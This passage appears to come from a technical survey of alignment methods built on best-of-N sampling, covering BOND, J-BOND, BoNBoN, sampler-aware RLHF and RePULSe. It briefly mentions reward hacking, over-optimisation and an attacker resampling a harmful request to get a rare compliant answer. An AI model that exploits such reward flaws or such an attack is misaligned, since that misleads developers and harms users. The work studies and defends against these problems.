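In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) train a network to imitate best-of-N by minimising the reverse KL divergence from the network to the best-of-N distribution. Under the approximation derived earlier, this is RLHF with reward log F(y) and β = 1/(N − 1), where F(y) is the share of base-model responses that score no higher than y. In their tests on controlled generation and summarisation, best-of-N itself worked best. The network trained to imitate it came second, ahead of models trained with the usual KL-penalised reward.

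Using log F(y) as the reward teaches a model to avoid bad responses more than to seek excellent ones. Log F rises by 3.9 from the 1st percentile to the median, but by only 0.7 from the median to the top. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the objective less prone to reward hacking.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) combines two losses. As Sessa and colleagues describe them, one trains the model on the best response in each set, and the other applies DPO to pairs of the best and worst responses. The resulting models had high win rates (a judge often preferred their responses to the base model's), and other features of their writing changed little.

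BOND minimises a weighted sum of both KL directions, called the Jeffreys divergence:

(1 − w) KL(best-of-N‖π) + w KL(π‖best-of-N)

The first term, forward KL, is ordinary training on best-of-N winners, and the second, reverse KL, is reinforcement learning. Sessa and colleagues tested this on news summaries with N = 8. Weighting the two terms equally reduced both divergences, and the summaries ranked about as high as with reverse KL alone. Forward KL alone produced lower-ranking summaries.

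J-BOND, the practical version of the algorithm, repeatedly imitates best-of-2. For each prompt, it draws one response from the model being trained and two from an "anchor", a slowly moving average of that model's recent weights. The better of the two anchor responses becomes a training example. The model's own response receives a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses and 0 otherwise. The value −log 16 gives a median response the correct average reward, log 0.5. Such a response scores below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, and a quarter of −log 16 is log 0.5.

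On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved higher rewards for a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm did at any of the four values of β tested. But J-BOND has no fixed target, because its anchor moves with the model. The effective N therefore keeps growing, and developers have to decide when to stop training. Sessa and colleagues acknowledge that too large an N eventually leads to over-optimisation.

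Distillation removes most of the computation and delay of best-of-N, but the reward can no longer be changed at inference time. The distilled network also only approximates best-of-N, and using more computation on a prompt doesn't correct its errors.

### Training with the later sampler in mind

A developer can also use RLHF and then apply an inference-time sampler to the trained model. If both steps use the same reward, they apply the tilt twice. Suppose RLHF reaches the target for β = 1 exactly, and the sampler then tilts the trained model with β = 1 again. The result is the base model's target for β = 0.5, because the values of 1/β add. In the four-response example, D's probability rises from 21% to 79%.

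A model that gives the best single responses may also be a poor starting point for best-of-N. Suppose model X always gives a response better than 80% of the base model's. Half of model Y's responses are better than 99% of the base model's, and the other half are better than only 30%. With one response each, X beats the base model 80% of the time and Y beats it 64.5% of the time. If all three models use best-of-4, X's responses are no better than before, but the base model's are, so X beats it only 41% of the time. Y's four responses include at least one from its better half 94% of the time, and Y beats the base model 90% of the time.

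Balashankar and colleagues therefore choose π to maximise

(win rate of T(π) against T(π0)) − β KL(π‖π0)

where T is the sampling procedure that will follow training. They prove that ordinary RLHF can solve this problem if it uses a suitably transformed reward. Finding the exact transformation is impractical for real models in general, so their algorithm works in three steps:

1. Score 100 base-model responses to each training prompt, and replace each reward with its percentile u among them.
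2. Transform the percentile to suit the later sampler, for example into exp(10u) for best-of-4.
3. Run RLHF with the transformed reward.

The exponential gives the most weight to differences near the top. At t = 10, a response at the 100th percentile gets 2.7 times the reward of one at the 90th. An attacker, by contrast, can send the same harmful request many times and keep the worst response. If a model complies 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. Training against this "worst-of-N" procedure uses −exp(−10u) for N = 4, which penalises the lowest-ranking responses most heavily.

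Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on PaLM-2 S, a Google language model. Compared with the best of the other training methods, it raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries, and worst-of-4 win rates on harmlessness by up to 5%. These modest gains depend on the judgments of a larger PaLM-2 model, which agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time.

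Takakura and colleagues extend the idea to several rewards that users choose among after training. In one of their examples, a response is a number y between 0 and 1. One user's reward is 1 − y² and the other's is 1 − (1 − y)², so the first wants a low number and the second a high one. Training on the average reward yields a model that always answers 0.5, which gives each user a reward of 0.75. If each user instead gets whichever of two draws scores higher on their own reward, the best model spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1. Each user then receives 0.83 on average, but would receive only 0.67 from a single draw.

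Their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model showed the same trade-off. The models trained for later sampling were no better than standard ones when they gave a single response. With best-of-4, the sampler could choose among their more varied responses, which gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by larger reward models.

### Using a sampler to find rare failures

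RLHF directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when it draws that response during training. As the model improves, it draws fewer of them, so progress on rare failures slows down. RePULSe, the method in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, uses a second network to look for them. The sampler's target is a tilt towards low rewards:

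σ(y) ∝ πθ(y) exp(−r(y)/β)

Here πθ is the model in training, and β controls how strongly the sampler favors low rewards, separately from any KL penalty. Suppose one bad response has a reward of −7 and a probability of one in a million, while all others have a reward of 3. With β = 1, the tilt multiplies the bad response's relative weight by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, so about one in 46 samples from σ is the bad response.

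The second network learns to approximate σ by minimising forward KL with a version of contrastive twist learning, because the aim is to cover as many kinds of failure as possible. Importance weights then correct its samples. The main model trains on the loss

−E_πθ[r(y)] + α E_σ[log πθ(y)]

The first term raises the average reward, the second lowers the probability of the bad responses that the sampler finds, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Each update treats σ as fixed.

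One test limited responses from DistilGPT2, a small language model, to two tokens, which made it possible to compute the total probability of responses containing a listed swear word. This probability fell quickly and then levelled off under standard reinforcement learning, but under RePULSe it kept falling to a much lower level, at almost the same average reward.

Larger tests used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, responses of up to 20 and 100 tokens, and a mix of ordinary and adversarial prompts. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average penalised reward and the frequency of very low-reward responses, especially where these were already rare. It also appeared to make an automated attack less successful, though that test had only ten prompts. All methods had the same sampling budget, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model.

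This advantage depended on training the main model almost to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, which made convergence slower, RePULSe fell well behind standard methods that made twice as many updates. The second network is also a security risk, since its purpose is to write harmful responses. RePULSe searches only for responses that the reward model scores low, so it would not find D, which the reward model overrates.
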